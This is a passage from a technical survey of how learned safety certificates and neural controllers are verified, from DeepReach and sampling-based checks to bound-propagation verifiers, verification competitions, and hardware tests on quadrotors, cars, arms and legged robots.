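The best-known neural version of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin (2020) introduced in *DeepReach*. It represents the value function $V(s,t)$ as a network. Let $l(s)$ be the distance to a collision, negative if one has occurred. The exact value function satisfies

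$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H(s,t),\; l(s) - V(s,t)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(s,T) = l(s)$$

where $H$ is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise $V$ against the worst disturbance. The network first learns the known values at the final time $T$. Training then moves gradually back to earlier times and penalises the amount by which the left-hand equation fails at 65,000 uniformly sampled states. This approach needs no precomputed solutions, but it does need accurate gradients. Networks with sine functions provided them, while three more common types had errors about ten times as large.

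Bansal and Tomlin first tested DeepReach on a pursuit between two vehicles. The problem has three state variables when described by the vehicles' relative position and heading, and a nearly exact solution is known. The learned unsafe set had a volume error of 0.43%. They then described the same pursuit with six variables, three per vehicle. The error in the learned values hardly changed, and training took 17 hours instead of 16.

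With a third vehicle, the problem has nine state variables. Earlier methods analysed the vehicles in pairs and missed states where one vehicle cannot escape the pursuer without hitting the other. DeepReach found such states. Another problem, where two cars pass a stranded one, has ten variables and took 25 hours. Both problems are much too large for grid methods, so there is no reference solution to check the results against. The grid for the three-variable problem had 101 points per axis, about a million in total, and the same spacing in nine dimensions would need about $10^{18}$. Bansal and Tomlin show example trajectories for the larger problems but give no failure rate. They write that prediction errors are inevitable and make theoretical guarantees difficult.

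### Correcting the learned set

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, proposed a way to remove the unsafe part of a DeepReach solution. In theory, every state with a positive learned value is safe. Their method raises this threshold from zero to

$$\delta = \max\{\tilde V(s,0) : \text{the learned safety policy fails from } s\}$$

Every state with a learned value above $\delta$ is then provably safe in the model. But computing $\delta$ exactly means searching every state for the worst failure, so the program estimates $\delta$ by sampling. It runs simulations from $N$ random states in the claimed region, raises the threshold to the highest learned value among the failures, and repeats with fresh samples until every sample in a batch passes. This usually took three or four rounds.

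The theorem requires $N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1)$ samples per round. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, that is 75,683 samples, about twice as many as with the simpler formula above. The researchers demonstrated the method on a car with three state variables and a network they had deliberately undertrained. The result is a probabilistic statement about the corrected region, even though the definition of $\delta$ would support a hard guarantee.

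A single failure with a high learned value can eliminate most of the region. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If $k$ of $N$ samples fail, the tester can claim any $\varepsilon$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing at most $k$ failures if their true share is $\varepsilon$, and setting $k = 0$ gives the earlier formula. One learned safe set for a three-car system with nine state variables had 731 failures in 3,684,118 samples, which supports the claim, at 90% confidence, that 99.979% of its states are safe. Accepting failures enlarged the assured region by about 45% but lowered the guaranteed share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974%.

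For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, the method found no region that met a target of 99.99%. This system has only six state variables, fewer than the three-car system, so dimension alone does not determine how well a network learns. Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, giving much less weight to errors on the cautious side, and recovered a sizeable region.

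Lin and Bansal checked a version of the nine-variable problem that is easier to verify than the one DeepReach was built for, because the controller steers all three cars and one simulation shows whether a starting state is safe under the learned policy. In the original problem, one vehicle is a pursuer that tries to cause a collision. Checking that problem would require simulating the worst possible pursuit, and a learned pursuer that performs poorly would make unsafe states look safe. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

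### Certificates that learn alongside the agent

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) presents CRABS, an algorithm that trains a barrier function, a dynamics model and a policy together. CRABS starts with a safe policy that earns little reward, explores only within the region that the barrier function accepts, and enlarges this region as the model improves.

The network's design builds in two of the three conditions for a barrier certificate:

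$$h_\phi(s) = 1 - \log\!\big(1 + e^{f_\phi(s) - f_\phi(s_0)}\big) - B(s)$$

The function $B$ is close to zero in typical safe states and above 1 in every unsafe one. So for any network $f_\phi$, $h_\phi$ is negative in all unsafe states and about 0.31 at the starting state $s_0$. The third condition is that the policy never leaves the accepted region. To train for this, CRABS keeps a set of candidate states and moves them, partly at random, towards states that violate the condition most. This search is much better than uniform sampling at finding rare failures, but it can still miss the worst one.

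Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state variables. In three of them, the best behaviour lies close to the safety limit. CRABS had no violations during training in four runs per task, while the other algorithms had many. Even on the two-variable pendulum, the earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories. A version of CRABS with a handcrafted barrier function also had many violations.

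After four runs without a violation, the chance that another run of the same task would contain one could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Luo and Ma say explicitly that they do not aim for an end-to-end formal guarantee, because the search may miss counterexamples and they estimate the model's error range heuristically from several networks. They kept the tasks small because learning an accurate enough model was already difficult in higher dimensions.

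Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, moved to larger systems with RESPO. It learns the probability $p(s)$ that the agent will ever break the constraint from state $s$, using the update

$$p(s) \leftarrow \max\{\mathbb{1}[s \text{ is unsafe}],\; \gamma\, p(s')\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. When $p$ is low, the policy pursues reward and tries to keep future cost at zero. When it is high, the policy concentrates on reducing cost. The factor $\gamma$ makes learning converge but also understates distant danger. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain violation 100 steps ahead counts as a probability of 0.37.

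The paper proves that RESPO converges to a locally optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions and the learning rates follow certain schedules. The tests used neural networks with up to 76 observed numbers, which are not the same as state variables. RESPO reached zero violations on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and had low but generally non-zero costs elsewhere. In a task with buttons and moving obstacles, a competing reachability method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. RESPO uses reachability as a training signal but does not check $p$ after training, so it does not produce a certificate.

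| Method | State variables | Failures | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach, two vehicles | 3 | 0.43% volume error | Comparison with a reference solution |
| DeepReach, larger problems | 9 and 10 | No rate given | Example trajectories |
| DeepReach, checked by Lin and Bansal | 9 | 731 of 3,684,118 samples | Independent random samples |
| CRABS | 2 to 4 | None in four training runs per task | Search for counterexamples |
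| RESPO | Up to 76 observations | None on HalfCheetah, low elsewhere | None after training |

### Refuting a certificate

A sound verifier must rule out failures in every state, not only the sampled ones. Vertovec and colleagues write the conditions for a CBF as one logical formula that must hold in every state. Earlier work passed the negation of this formula to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. Any solution is a state where the certificate fails, and if the solver shows that none exists, the certificate is valid. For the cart, one line of algebra serves the same purpose, refuting $\tilde h$ even though it would pass most tests with 100 samples.

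Verifiers that use bounds can also be inconclusive. If the lower bound on a condition is negative somewhere in a region, the condition may fail there, or the bound may be too loose. The verifier then splits the region and tries again. Refuting a certificate requires finding a state where the condition fails, so failing to prove the certificate does not refute it.

Larger samples can also refute certificates. The learned set for three cars failed in about one of every 5,000 samples, so a test with 1,000 samples would have had an 82% chance of finding no failures. More than 700 later simulations showed that the set was partly unsafe.

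### Conformal and scenario-based checks

Recent papers often describe sampled checks as conformal prediction, which UNISafe uses to set its threshold, or as scenario optimisation, which requires a condition to hold on random cases instead of all cases. Lin and Bansal proved that split conformal prediction, the most common form, reduces to a scenario method, so using one instead of the other does not give a stronger kind of guarantee.

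*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set can contain a new trajectory with the promised probability and still be far from the full reachable set. Suppose a robot stays within 10 centimetres of its path in 999 of 1,000 runs and swerves by 5 metres in the other. A 10-centimetre band around the path has 99.9% coverage but understates by almost 5 metres how far the robot can swerve, so it would be a poor basis for deciding where a person may stand.

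*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) moves the sampling closer to where the system needs it, using a simulated drone race with twelve state variables. Before the race, the program computes a cautious safe region from simulated pairs of nearby starting states. During the race, if the drone is outside this region, the program simulates random states in a ball around the nearest point on the region's edge and shrinks the ball until a fresh batch passes. The learned policy flies the drone inside the accepted regions, and a planning algorithm takes over elsewhere. The paper reports more successful overtaking than with the comparison methods.

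Both guarantees still refer to the sampling distribution. The local one limits the share of bad states in the ball, but the drone is in one particular state, reached through the agent's own choices. The global one limits the probability that a random state is both accepted and unsafe. If 5% of sampled states are accepted and this limit is 1%, up to a fifth of the accepted states could be unsafe.

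Smith and colleagues also leave certifying the whole shrink-and-test procedure to future work. This gap looks easy to close. If every round uses fresh samples, $M$ rounds multiply the chance of wrongly accepting a ball by at most $M$, and reducing $\beta$ to compensate takes few extra samples.

### When a statistical statement is enough

A bound on the failure rate is enough if the samples come from the conditions of use and the application can tolerate failures at that rate. For example, a warehouse operator could record the states in which a safety filter takes over from a fixed controller, then simulate the safety policy from an independent random sample of those states. If the simulator is accurate and the warehouse doesn't change, the result would bound how often the safety policy fails after the filter takes over.

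Whether the failure rate is tolerable depends on how often the filter acts. If 1,000 robots each trigger it 100 times a day, a bound of 7 failures per million activations still allows about five failures a week. Showing a rate below one in a billion at 99.9% confidence takes about 7 billion simulations without a failure. This may be feasible on fast hardware, but at such low rates, errors in the simulator probably matter more than the number of samples.

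Sampling is poorly suited to cases where something seeks out the certificate's weak spots, such as a pursuing vehicle or a reinforcement learning agent that earns more reward near the edge of the safe region. An agent that is still learning also changes the states it visits with every update. Repeating a million-sample check after each of 1,000 updates would take a billion simulations, and each check could start only after it was known which states the new policy visits. A proof that covers every state doesn't need to be repeated as long as the certificate and the system stay the same.

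## How large are the largest formally certified learned controllers?

Proving a learned certificate correct takes more work as the system grows, even though testing it takes the same number of samples for a pendulum as for a humanoid. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's competition for tools that verify neural network controllers. The largest systems in the competition have twelve state variables, and no controller has more than a thousand neurons.

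### Searching for a counterexample

The solvers described in the previous section, known as satisfiability solvers, search for a state that violates a property. A network's activation functions make this search difficult. A ReLU unit, one of the most common types, passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so it behaves in one of two ways. Two layers of 64 such units have up to $2^{128}$ combinations of these behaviors, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. A solver can rule out many of them at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

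Mixed-integer programming gives the same choice to an optimisation program. Suppose a unit's input $y$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. Its output $z$ then satisfies

$$z \ge 0,\quad z \ge y,\quad z \le u\,b,\quad z \le y - l(1-b),\quad b \in \{0,1\}$$

The inequalities force $z = y$ when $b = 1$ and $z = 0$ when $b = 0$. The program searches over all states and all values of $b$ for the worst outcome. This description is exact for ReLU networks, but curved functions first need an approximation with a known error.

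The best-known early proofs of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented a solver called Reluplex and applied it to 45 networks that approximate the system's decision tables. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. One property they checked is that the score for the advisory "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

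These proofs cover only the network, not how the aircraft responds to an advisory or whether a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart. Separation depends on the closed loop, in which the network's output changes the state and the new state becomes the network's next input. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited range of properties that engineers can express for networks among the current challenges.

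### Bound propagation by hand

Bound propagation avoids the combinations by enclosing each unit's output between two straight lines. Suppose a network computes a robot's speed from two sensor readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. Its hidden layer has two ReLU units with the inputs

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

and the speed is the sum of their outputs, $z_1 + z_2$. An engineer wants to prove that it never exceeds 2.5.

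Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each output lies between 0 and 2. Adding the two maxima gives a bound of 4, which is too high. A straight line that joins the ends of the ReLU curve gives $z \le y/2 + 1$ for each unit, and therefore

$$z_1 + z_2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2) + 2 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

This is tighter because $x_2$ raises one unit's input and lowers the other's by the same amount. The calculation with separate ranges leaves out that connection.

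The bound is still above 2.5, so the verifier splits the region and repeats the calculation for each part, a procedure called branch and bound. The new lines give a bound of 1.33 where $x_1$ is negative and 2.67 where it is positive, so the verifier splits the positive half again at $x_2 = 0$. In the part where $x_2$ is positive, $y_1$ can't be negative, so $z_1 = y_1$ exactly and the bound falls to 2.5. The other part gives the same result by symmetry. After examining five regions, the verifier has proved the property for every possible reading. The true maximum is 2, and a target closer to it would have taken more splits.

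### From two state variables to four

A control barrier function is harder to verify than this speed limit, because its condition contains the rate of change $\dot h$. That rate multiplies the network's gradient by the system's velocity. Vertovec and colleagues, whose verifier the previous section mentioned, bound the gradient by working backwards through the layers. They also need a bound for each product of two uncertain numbers $p$ and $q$. If $p_L$ and $q_L$ are the lowest possible values, then $(p - p_L)(q - q_L)$ cannot be negative, so

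$$pq \ge p_L q + p\,q_L - p_L q_L$$

The right-hand side is linear, so bounds on $p$ and $q$ can pass through it. The program also approximates the system's equations with linear functions and bounds the error. It covers the state space with triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits a piece along its longest edge if the result is inconclusive.

Vertovec and colleagues compared their method with the solver dReal on identical networks, using a graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

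| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Regions examined | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | No result listed |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timeout |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timeout |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | No result listed |

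In the cases where dReal finished, bound propagation was more than 300 times faster. It also handled the larger network well. That network, the Darboux certificate, has about 66,000 parameters, roughly 15 times as many as Barrier 2 or Barrier 3. The verifier needed 2.6 to 6.4 times as many regions for it, and each region took 10 to 14 times as long.

The number of regions grew far more with two extra state variables than with a fifteenfold increase in parameters. The cart-pole uses the same 64-by-64 layers as Barrier 2 and Barrier 3 but needed between 850 and 2,100 times as many regions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because the equations and the shapes of the safe sets also differ.

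All six networks are certificates, not controllers. Four of the systems have no control input. For the cart-pole, a safety filter could use the certificate to check a policy of any size, but the verified condition covers only states within a fixed box. A proof for unlimited time also needs the accepted region to stay away from the box's edges, because the system could otherwise leave through them. The cart-pole's safety rule limits only the cart's position, so it does not ensure that the region stays away from the edges set by the pole's angle and speed.

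### Controllers that provably settle

Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, verify the controller itself and deal with the edges explicitly. They train a controller together with a Lyapunov function $V$, the "height in a bowl" from the pendulum proof. For every state $s$ in a box $B$, with next state $s'$, they then prove

$$V(s) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big[\,V(s') \le (1-\kappa)\,V(s) \;\text{ and }\; s' \in B\,\big]$$

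The states with $V < \rho$ form the certified region. From each of them, $V$ shrinks by at least a fraction $\kappa$ per step and the system stays in the box, so the guarantee has no time limit. The condition compares $V$ at successive steps, so checking it doesn't require the gradient of $V$, but the proof doesn't cover what happens between steps.

Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box and then certified only a level set that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues show how much of the safe region this can miss, using a two-variable system that moves 10% closer to its target at every step. The whole square from −1 to 1 is safe, but the largest circle inside it covers only 79% of the area. The same calculation in six dimensions gives 8%. For a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, with six state variables, the older condition didn't work because the training program could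 always find states that violated it.

The training program searches for violations by following the gradient, which is fast but can miss some. The sound verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs only after training and combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for the quadrotor, whose controller has two layers of eight units and about 150 parameters.

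A second quadrotor task took 8.9 hours. The drone has to hold its height using six lidar rays, from which another small network estimates its state. The proof has eight variables, four for the drone's state and four for the errors in the estimate. It covers a region within 10 centimetres of the target height and with no more than 36 degrees of tilt. Yang and colleagues describe this as the first formal neural certificate for a quadrotor that relies on such measurements. They leave camera images and higher-dimensional systems to future work.

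α,β-CROWN verified networks trained with DITL, a method that uses mixed-integer programming, faster than DITL did. Verification took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart-pole, and 217 seconds instead of 1,935 for an aircraft model with six variables. Researchers preparing this comparison found an error in DITL's code for the aircraft. The program was supposed to skip only states where all six variables were close to zero, but it skipped every state where at least one was. If the variables range from −1 to 1 and "close" means within 0.1, the check missed about 47% of the region it was meant to cover. DITL's developers corrected the code, but the new version could not complete training on the aircraft.

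Later work has not moved far beyond six to eight state variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) checks three systems with six variables, mostly empirically, but proves that the planar quadrotor never leaves a certain region. The method produced working controllers for a full quadrotor with twelve variables, but a longer search often found counterexamples. The paper attributes the verifier's difficulties in higher dimensions to loose bounds on the product of gradient and velocity. Each extra state variable adds another such product, and the errors in these bounds can accumulate.

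*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) also uses two layers of eight units for its planar quadrotor. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) lists high-dimensional systems as future work.

Benchmarks based on these proofs can be easier than the original task. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes tests on Yang and colleagues' quadrotor models. The tools check random parts of the original region, which the organisers sized to suit the time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a version that replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network, so a proof covers only a learned model of the quadrotor.

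### Following the loop for a few seconds

Set-based reachability checks safety only up to a fixed time. The program starts with a set of states and bounds the commands the network could give in those states. It then encloses every state the system could reach before the next command, and repeats from there. If no enclosure touches an unsafe state, the system stays safe until the last step.

In the 2026 competition, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted twelve benchmarks on the same hardware. The largest controller that any of them verified has three hidden layers of 64 units and flies a quadrotor with twelve state variables. The quadrotor must climb to a height of about one metre and be there after five seconds, during which the controller issues 50 commands. CORA proved this in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes.

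The result is less general than the twelve variables make it sound, because only six of them, the position and velocity components, start with a range of values, from −0.4 to 0.4. The angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could verify only a starting set 100 times smaller in each of the six dimensions, or a trillion times smaller in volume.

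More frequent commands make verification harder. A cart-pole has only four variables, but it receives a command every 0.02 seconds and has to be nearly still between the eighth and tenth seconds. That takes 500 commands, ten times as many as the quadrotor. If each step made the enclosure 1% too wide and these errors multiplied, the enclosure would be 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 steps and 145 times as wide after 500. CORA was the only tool to verify the cart-pole, and only with the starting range of each variable cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

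Two of the benchmarks use controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In one, a robot with four state variables must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with two layers of 64 units trained in the standard way, on individual states, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets of states. The training method can therefore make a controller much faster to verify without making it smaller.

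The other controller docks a spacecraft. It has four state variables and two layers of 256 units, or about 68,000 parameters, and no tool has verified it for the required 40 seconds. CORA's bounds on the reachable states grew uncontrollably, even though its simulations looked stable. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the safety rule, a speed limit that rises with distance from the docking target, and describe the controller as fairly simple.

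The competition also includes VerticalCAS, a closed-loop benchmark related to ACAS Xu. Its nine networks, each with five layers of 20 units, advise a pilot to climb or descend. The property to verify is that two aircraft stay at least 100 feet apart vertically during the next ten seconds, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. The tools simplify this by assuming that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer at that moment.

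CORA and CROWN-Reach tested four initial rates of descent. Under the less favourable assumption, they verified the slowest and found violations for the other three. The proofs for the slowest descent cover only two ways of responding, not every sequence of choices a pilot could make.

Verification results can depend even on how often a controller is assumed to update its command. Three tools verified a pendulum whose network updates its command every 0.05 seconds, but the same controller fails under the continuous updates that Immrax assumes.

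The tools solved almost the same set of problems in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster. Better bounds may still help. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds curvature information to straight-line bounds, which greatly reduced the number of branches for a six-variable quadrotor with linear equations and a network of two 32-unit layers.

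### The largest cases side by side

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Property | Horizon | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 inputs, network alone | 6 × 50, in each of 45 networks | Advisory scores obey a rule | None | Varies by property | Guy Katz and colleagues |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 (certificate) | Stays safe | Unlimited, within the box | 145 s | Vertovec and colleagues |
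| Cart-pole, barrier function | 4 | 64, 64 (certificate) | Cart stays on track | Unlimited, within the box | 36 min | Vertovec and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8, 8 | Returns to hovering | Unlimited | 1.1 h | Yang and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8, including 4 estimation errors | 8, 8, plus 8, 8 for the estimator | Returns to target height | Unlimited | 8.9 h | Yang and colleagues |
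| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 5 × 20, in each of 9 networks | Avoids a near collision | 10 s | Under 1 s | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Navigation robot | 4 | 64, 64 | Avoids obstacle, reaches goal | 6 s | 2.3 s with set-based training | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | 64, 64, 64 | Reaches target height | 5 s | 33 s | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 256, 256 | Obeys speed limit | 40 s | Not verified | Sasaki and colleagues |

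The times come from different computers and problems, so they show only the rough scale of the work.

### Dimension, horizon and network size

The verified controller for the full quadrotor has about 9,300 parameters, slightly more than the well-known humanoid locomotion policy that Achiam and colleagues trained with CPO in 2017. But the humanoid has 102 state variables and has to keep walking for far longer than five seconds.

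For guarantees with no time limit, state dimension is the first obstacle. A certificate with 66,000 parameters took 145 seconds to verify for a two-dimensional system, while a controller with about 150 parameters took more than an hour for a six-dimensional one. Special structure can remove this obstacle. The certificate by Alavi and colleagues for a system with 13,659 state variables relies on an ordering property that legged robots are not known to have.

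For guarantees over a few seconds, the width of the starting set and the number of steps can matter more than dimension. CORA handled twelve variables over 50 steps more easily than four variables over 500. CORA represents sets as curved shapes, and many operations on these shapes take polynomial time, so computation time does not always grow exponentially with dimension.

The number of parts to check grows exponentially with the number of variables when a tool has to split every variable. If the quadrotor's other six variables also had starting ranges, and CROWN-Reach had to halve each range, it would have 64 times as many parts to check. At the same speed, the proof would take about two and a half days instead of 58 minutes. Halving the range of each of the humanoid's 102 variables once would produce about $5 \times 10^{30}$ parts.

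Network size appears to be a smaller obstacle, but there is less evidence for controllers than for certificates. The docking controller is the largest in the table and the only one that no tool could verify. Nobody has tested whether a smaller network would have solved the problem. Policies that process camera images would also need a sound bound on what the camera can show, whatever the size of their networks.

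## What do experiments on quadrotors, legged robots and cars show?

The proofs in the previous section are about systems of equations, and they hold on a real machine only while its motors, sensors and computers stay within the error bounds the proofs assume. In some hardware experiments, researchers prove safety for a much simpler model of the machine and measure how far the machine departs from it. In others, they learn a safety function for the machine's whole body and test it.

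### A quadrotor above a hard floor

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, let a quadrotor learn to control its height while a Hamilton–Jacobi filter kept it away from the floor and ceiling. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe the model behind the filter as a simple point mass. It has only two state variables, altitude $x_1$ and vertical speed $x_2$:

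$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = k_T u + k_0 - 9.8 + d(x)$$

Here $u$ is the thrust command, and the researchers found the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ by running the motors on a scale. The disturbance $d$ stands for every force the model leaves out. A separate on-board controller kept the vehicle level, and a motion-capture system in the room measured its state.

The proof needs a bound on $d$. If full thrust can slow a fall by 5 metres per second squared, a vehicle falling at 3 metres per second stops within 0.9 metres. If $d$ can pull it down at up to 1.5 metres per second squared, the filter has to allow 1.29 metres. If $d$ actually reaches 3, the vehicle needs 2.25 metres, and the filter acts too late.

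In the first flight, the filter assumed a bound of ±1.5 everywhere. The learning controller started with all its parameters at zero, so it commanded no thrust and the vehicle fell. Near the edge of the safe set, the filter applied full thrust, and the vehicle hovered just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the controller began to climb, and after 60 it roughly followed its target heights. The filter slowed the learning because the controller learned little about its own commands while the filter was overriding them.

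In the second flight, the program replaced the fixed bound with a Gaussian process's 95% interval. The first interval, based on ten seconds of data, was too narrow, so the computed safe set was too large. A second check compensated by repeatedly handing control to the safety policy when the measured disturbances approached the edge of the interval. With 20 seconds of data, the interval became more accurate and these interventions stopped.

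The check builds on a theorem about the filter's safety function $V$. For any $\alpha \ge 0$, the region where $V \ge \alpha$ is a control invariant set if the bound on $d$ holds at every state where $V = \alpha$. The vehicle cannot leave the region without crossing that surface, so errors in the bound elsewhere do not affect the result. However, the numerical methods of the time could estimate the joint probability for only about 25 points on such a surface, so Fisac and colleagues checked only the vehicle's current state. This weaker test ensures only that $V$ probably does not fall at that moment.

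In their last experiment, the researchers deliberately violated the model's assumptions. They set the filter's bound to ±2 and, after about 45 seconds, switched on a fan that blew at the vehicle from the side. Keeping the vehicle level then took more of the motors' power, which disturbed its vertical flight, although the model treats the two as independent. The quadrotor hit the ground several times without the extra check. When the check was on, the safety policy took over as soon as the measurements disagreed with the model, and the vehicle stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

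The assumption behind the hard guarantee no longer held at that point, and a check with a much weaker guarantee prevented the crash. The paper plots individual flights but does not report the number of trials, so it does not show how reliably the check works.

A successor, *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), updates the safe set from the previous solution instead of computing it from scratch. It also widens the interval to 99.7%. It tests the method in a realistic simulation of a small Crazyflie quadrotor.

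### A car at half a metre per second

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper et al., 2022) applies a filter to an F1TENTH car, a small racing car about 50 centimetres long. The model's five variables are the car's two position coordinates, its heading, its speed and the accumulated error of its speed controller. The filter computes every state the car could reach in the next two seconds and replaces the agent's command with the nearest one that avoids all obstacles.

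The researchers made the model conformant by recording the real car and choosing error bounds that covered the recordings. The bound on unexplained acceleration was 0.007 metres per second squared, about 200 times tighter than the quadrotor's first bound. Such a small error is plausible because the experiment limited the commanded speed to 0.5 metres per second. The model assumes that the wheels roll without sliding, which would not hold in a fast corner.

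The car located itself by comparing laser scans with a map, using a statistical method called a particle filter. It treated every cluster of laser points as an obstacle. The proof therefore depends on the position error staying within the recorded range and on the laser detecting every obstacle, though it may miss a glass door. Each projection took 0.14 seconds on average, during which the car could travel 7 centimetres. Kochdumper and colleagues explain how to include this delay in the proof by starting the prediction from wherever the car could be when the computation finishes.

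The trained agent drove into an obstacle without the filter, but went around it and reached its goal when the filter was on. The paper shows these trajectories but doesn't report the number of runs. The basic guarantee lasts only two seconds unless every plan ends in a safe stop or a failsafe planner can take over.

The same paper has better statistics from simulation. In 2,000 traffic scenarios with a four-variable car model, the agent collided ten times without the filter and never with it. With the filter, it also reached its goal slightly more often, in 96.25% of scenarios rather than 95.35%. The proof assumes that other drivers obey the traffic rules.

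In *Winning a Won Game*, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied F1TENTH racing, where the car has to overtake opponents and then stay ahead. The races were simulated, and the safety filter used learned value functions instead of a model with error bounds.

### An arm that can stop

A hard guarantee is easier to obtain for the six-joint robot arm of Thumm and colleagues than for many simpler machines, because their shield only has to ensure that the arm can always stop in time. If a person can move at 2 metres per second and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the shield has to allow for the person moving 40 centimetres. The shield builds on one that Thumm and Althoff published in 2022.

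In simulation, the shielded agent triggered an emergency stop in 2.5% of its decisions, and in up to 7.5% early in training. The researchers' earlier check on each planned movement cut this rate to about 0.25%. A constrained agent that tried to learn the same restraint from a cost signal never became useful, even after extensive tuning.

For the real arm, the paper refers to a video but doesn't report the number of trials. The proven guarantee could fail on hardware if the person moves faster than assumed, the system loses track of a hand, or the arm brakes more slowly than planned. A person can also walk into a stationary arm, which the specification does not count as a failure.

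The argument fails where stopping is not safe. In Safety Gym, a button can turn into a forbidden one while the robot is touching it, so Thumm and colleagues had to leave the rule against pressing wrong buttons out of their shield, and their agents did press some. The problem is more serious for legged robots, which may fall over if they freeze in mid-stride.

### Treating a walking robot as a point

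A quadruped with 12 joints has about 36 state variables: six for the position and orientation of its body, six for the corresponding velocities, and an angle and a speed for each joint. Many filters instead treat the robot as a point with two state variables, its coordinates on the floor, and assume it moves at whatever velocity $v$ the filter commands. A separate tracking controller then turns the velocity command into leg movements.

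A short theorem links the point to the robot. Let $h$ be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and suppose that the filter chooses $v$ so that $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ in the simple model. The real robot moves at $v + e$, where the tracking error $e$ is never larger than $\varepsilon$. This error can reduce $h$ at a rate of at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h - \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\big(1 - e^{-\alpha t}\big) \ge -\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

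A robot that starts in the safe area therefore never goes more than $\varepsilon/\alpha$ outside it, a property control theorists call input-to-state safety. With a tracking error of up to 0.2 metres per second and $\alpha = 2$ per second, the limit is 10 centimetres. Enlarging every obstacle by 10 centimetres restores the original guarantee.

Although the theorem is easy to prove, $\varepsilon$ is hard to bound. Engineers can record how closely a robot follows its commands, but the error on ice or after a stumble may be larger than any they recorded. For a real legged robot, $\varepsilon$ is normally measured or assumed, not proven.

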